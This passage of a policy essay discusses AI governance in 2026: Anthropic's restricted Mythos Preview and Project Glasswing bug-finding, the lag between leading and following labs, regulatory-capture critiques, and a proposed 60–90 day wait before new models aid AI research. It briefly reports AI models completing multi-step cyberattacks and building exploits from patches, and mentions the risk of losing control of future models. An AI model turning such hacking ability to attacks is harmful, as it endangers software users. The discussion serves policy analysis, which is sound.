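The first rival caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 23 days. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. GPT-5.5's weights were also closed, so OpenAI could still block misuse. If OpenAI had published them, defenders' preparation time would have ended within weeks, whatever Anthropic did. A rule covering all the leaders therefore protects that time better than one company's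 restraint.

Some partners used the time well. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla patched 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. A similar scan of version 148 with an older Claude model had found fewer than a tenth as many. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious.

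But finding flaws was the easy part. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The security company VulnCheck has tracked it:

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in the ledger | 26,153 | 37,966 |
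| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

The ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in about two months. By VulnCheck's count, fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a project's maintainers as of September, because people had to check them first.

In October, Anthropic tried to speed this up with a free scanner that sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, 2026). VulnCheck objects in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the scanner leaves the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

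The ledger understates what Glasswing achieved. It leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. There could be many such fixes, but outsiders can't count them. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticized Anthropic for asking people to trust it instead of releasing details, and doubted that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

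A patch also protects only the people who install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that projects need to release fixes faster because AI agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw. GLM-5.3 has already built exploits from Firefox patches. Some of Glasswing's work could therefore help attackers if users update slowly.

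Access also differed between countries. The Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June, according to Kahn's newsletter. The British government then began assessing whether such delays could leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled attacks.

No law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview or share it with defenders. The case is good evidence that a lag of several months is useful, but weaker evidence for the existing rules, which mostly require plans and reports. A rule could require developers to give defenders access before releasing any model with a large jump in hacking ability.

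### What the rules miss and what they cost

The simplest objection is that rules for the leaders don't bind companies that catch up later. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and put safeguards on Fable 5, but anyone can now download a model with similar hacking skills and try to remove its safeguards. Moonshot reportedly limited those skills before release, but it did so voluntarily.

Another objection is that rules could shrink the leaders' lead. If a rule slows the leaders' research by a month and the followers keep their pace, a five-month lag becomes four months, and defenders lose a month of the time that the rule was partly meant to give them.

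The effect of a rule depends on what it delays. If a leader finishes a model on schedule, gives it to defenders at once and waits two months before releasing it to everyone else, defenders lose no preparation time. They may gain some, because followers have to wait longer to study the model or train on its outputs. Rules that slow research are riskier for defenders, but may be necessary if the main worry is losing control of the next model.

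### The charge of regulatory capture

The most prominent critic of these rules is David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council. He accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it uses fear of AI to get rules that it can easily follow and its competitors can't.

In August, Sacks warned that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He argued that models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. In September, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law or an approval process that would replace product liability.

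After Amodei proposed new legislation in November, Sacks called the proposed requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He added that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Amodei had answered the main charge in August, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones. He said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also disputes that regulation would replace liability, arguing in the November essay that complying with AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

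Amodei's reply works well for the American state laws. A business that adapts a small model uses far fewer than 10^26 operations and earns far less than $500 million in revenue, so it escapes the burden Sacks describes. The reply works less well for two of Anthropic's other proposals, a lower compute threshold for large developers and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable open models. Those would apply to Anthropic's competitors, some of which could afford the cost less easily than Anthropic.

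The exemptions also create the gap that the first objection describes. A law that exempts every small developer is hard to call regulatory capture, but it doesn't cover a small developer with a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customize. Government-funded testing would ease the conflict between avoiding capture and covering small developers.

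Kahn accepts that large firms find it easier than small ones to comply with regulation, but doubts that this ends competition. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is a bit weak, since opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model.

People who want stricter rules also worry about regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Neither critic's argument depends on Amodei being insincere. A rule can be useful and still suit the company that proposed it, so lawmakers have to judge the rule by which companies it covers and what it costs those companies.

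### A 90-day wait and a 93-day lag

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. According to the passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), once a developer has a model with significantly greater capabilities, nobody could use it to improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

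Subtracting a waiting period from the public lag gives the wrong estimate of the leaders' remaining lead, for several reasons. Raschka measured that lag at 93 days in early December, so subtraction would put the remaining lead at 33 days with a 60-day wait and three days with a 90-day wait.

The wait delays the use of a new model for AI research and starts when training ends, while the lag is measured between public releases. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, a 60-day wait would have ended in mid-April, eight weeks before Fable 5 came out. The wait therefore need not have delayed that release. It would only have stopped Anthropic's staff from using the new model in their research during those two months.

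annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, shows how much depends on such details. A wait can start with the first or the final version of a model, and can block its internal use, its release or the training of the next version.

Researchers also keep working during the wait, using the previous model. Suppose they would work 20% faster with the new model. Then 90 days of work with the previous model would take 75 days with the new one, so a 90-day wait delays their research by 15 days. If the new model would double their speed, the wait delays it by 45 days.

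These losses add up because each much stronger model triggers another wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated a 60-day wait and found that it delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by a total of 126 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

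The effect on the lag also depends on whether the followers slow down. If they don't, a loss of 15 days per model would cut the lag from 93 days to 78 after one new model, and to 33 after four. They would probably slow down somewhat, because they learn from the leaders' releases. However, a follower outside the law's reach could use a newly released model in its own research immediately, while the company that made it had to wait.

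A company that waits alone takes a bigger risk, because other leaders can be only weeks behind. Anthropic has adopted a wait of just 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents this short wait as a sign of the pressure to keep up. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and says this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait.

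Even then, the proposal would add much less time than Amodei wants. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day wait would add about four months.

### How long the lag has to be

The measured lags are about three months for general capability and four to seven for hacking. Judging by how long similar work has taken, that is enough for some purposes and far too short for others:

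| Purpose | Time needed, roughly | Are three to seven months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning governments and other developers | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Patching software at a well-staffed company | Weeks to months | Often |
| Patching open-source software | More than seven months at the 2026 pace | No |
| Passing a law and putting it into force | One to several years | No |
| Binding international agreement | Years to decades | No |

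Testers can warn of a model's dangers quickly if they have access to it. AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 in the same month that OpenAI released the model. A lag of a few weeks between leaders and followers would be long enough for a warning, but only about dangers that someone tests for.

Patching depends more on staffing than on how long followers take to catch up. At a pace of 15 recorded fixes in two months, another three months would have helped maintainers little. More staff to check reports and write patches would let them fix more in the same time. A company like Mozilla needs much less time because it controls its own product and can send updates directly to users.

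Laws take longer to pass and put into force than any lag between leaders and followers measured in 2026. The Commerce Department still had not finalized President Biden's reporting rule when President Trump revoked the order behind it after 15 months. Illinois left more than five months just between signing its law and putting it into force. VandeHei and Allen observed that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, and eleven weeks is most of the current public lag.

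Lawmakers therefore have to act before they know exactly which danger is coming. If they start drafting a law only after the first dangerous model appears, the first open-weight copy will probably be out before the law is passed. A law that already lets an agency demand tests, designate a model or lengthen a waiting period can be useful in the few months before followers catch up.

International agreement takes even longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, a dedicated inspection agency and military confrontation, even though nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Governments can take smaller steps faster. In September, the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed.

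Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk from superintelligent AI very small. He thinks this is far longer than the American lead over China allows, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. Amodei is more optimistic about the United States acting first. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and can slow China in other ways, including tighter controls on chips. A lead of three to seven months is long enough for a 60-day wait.
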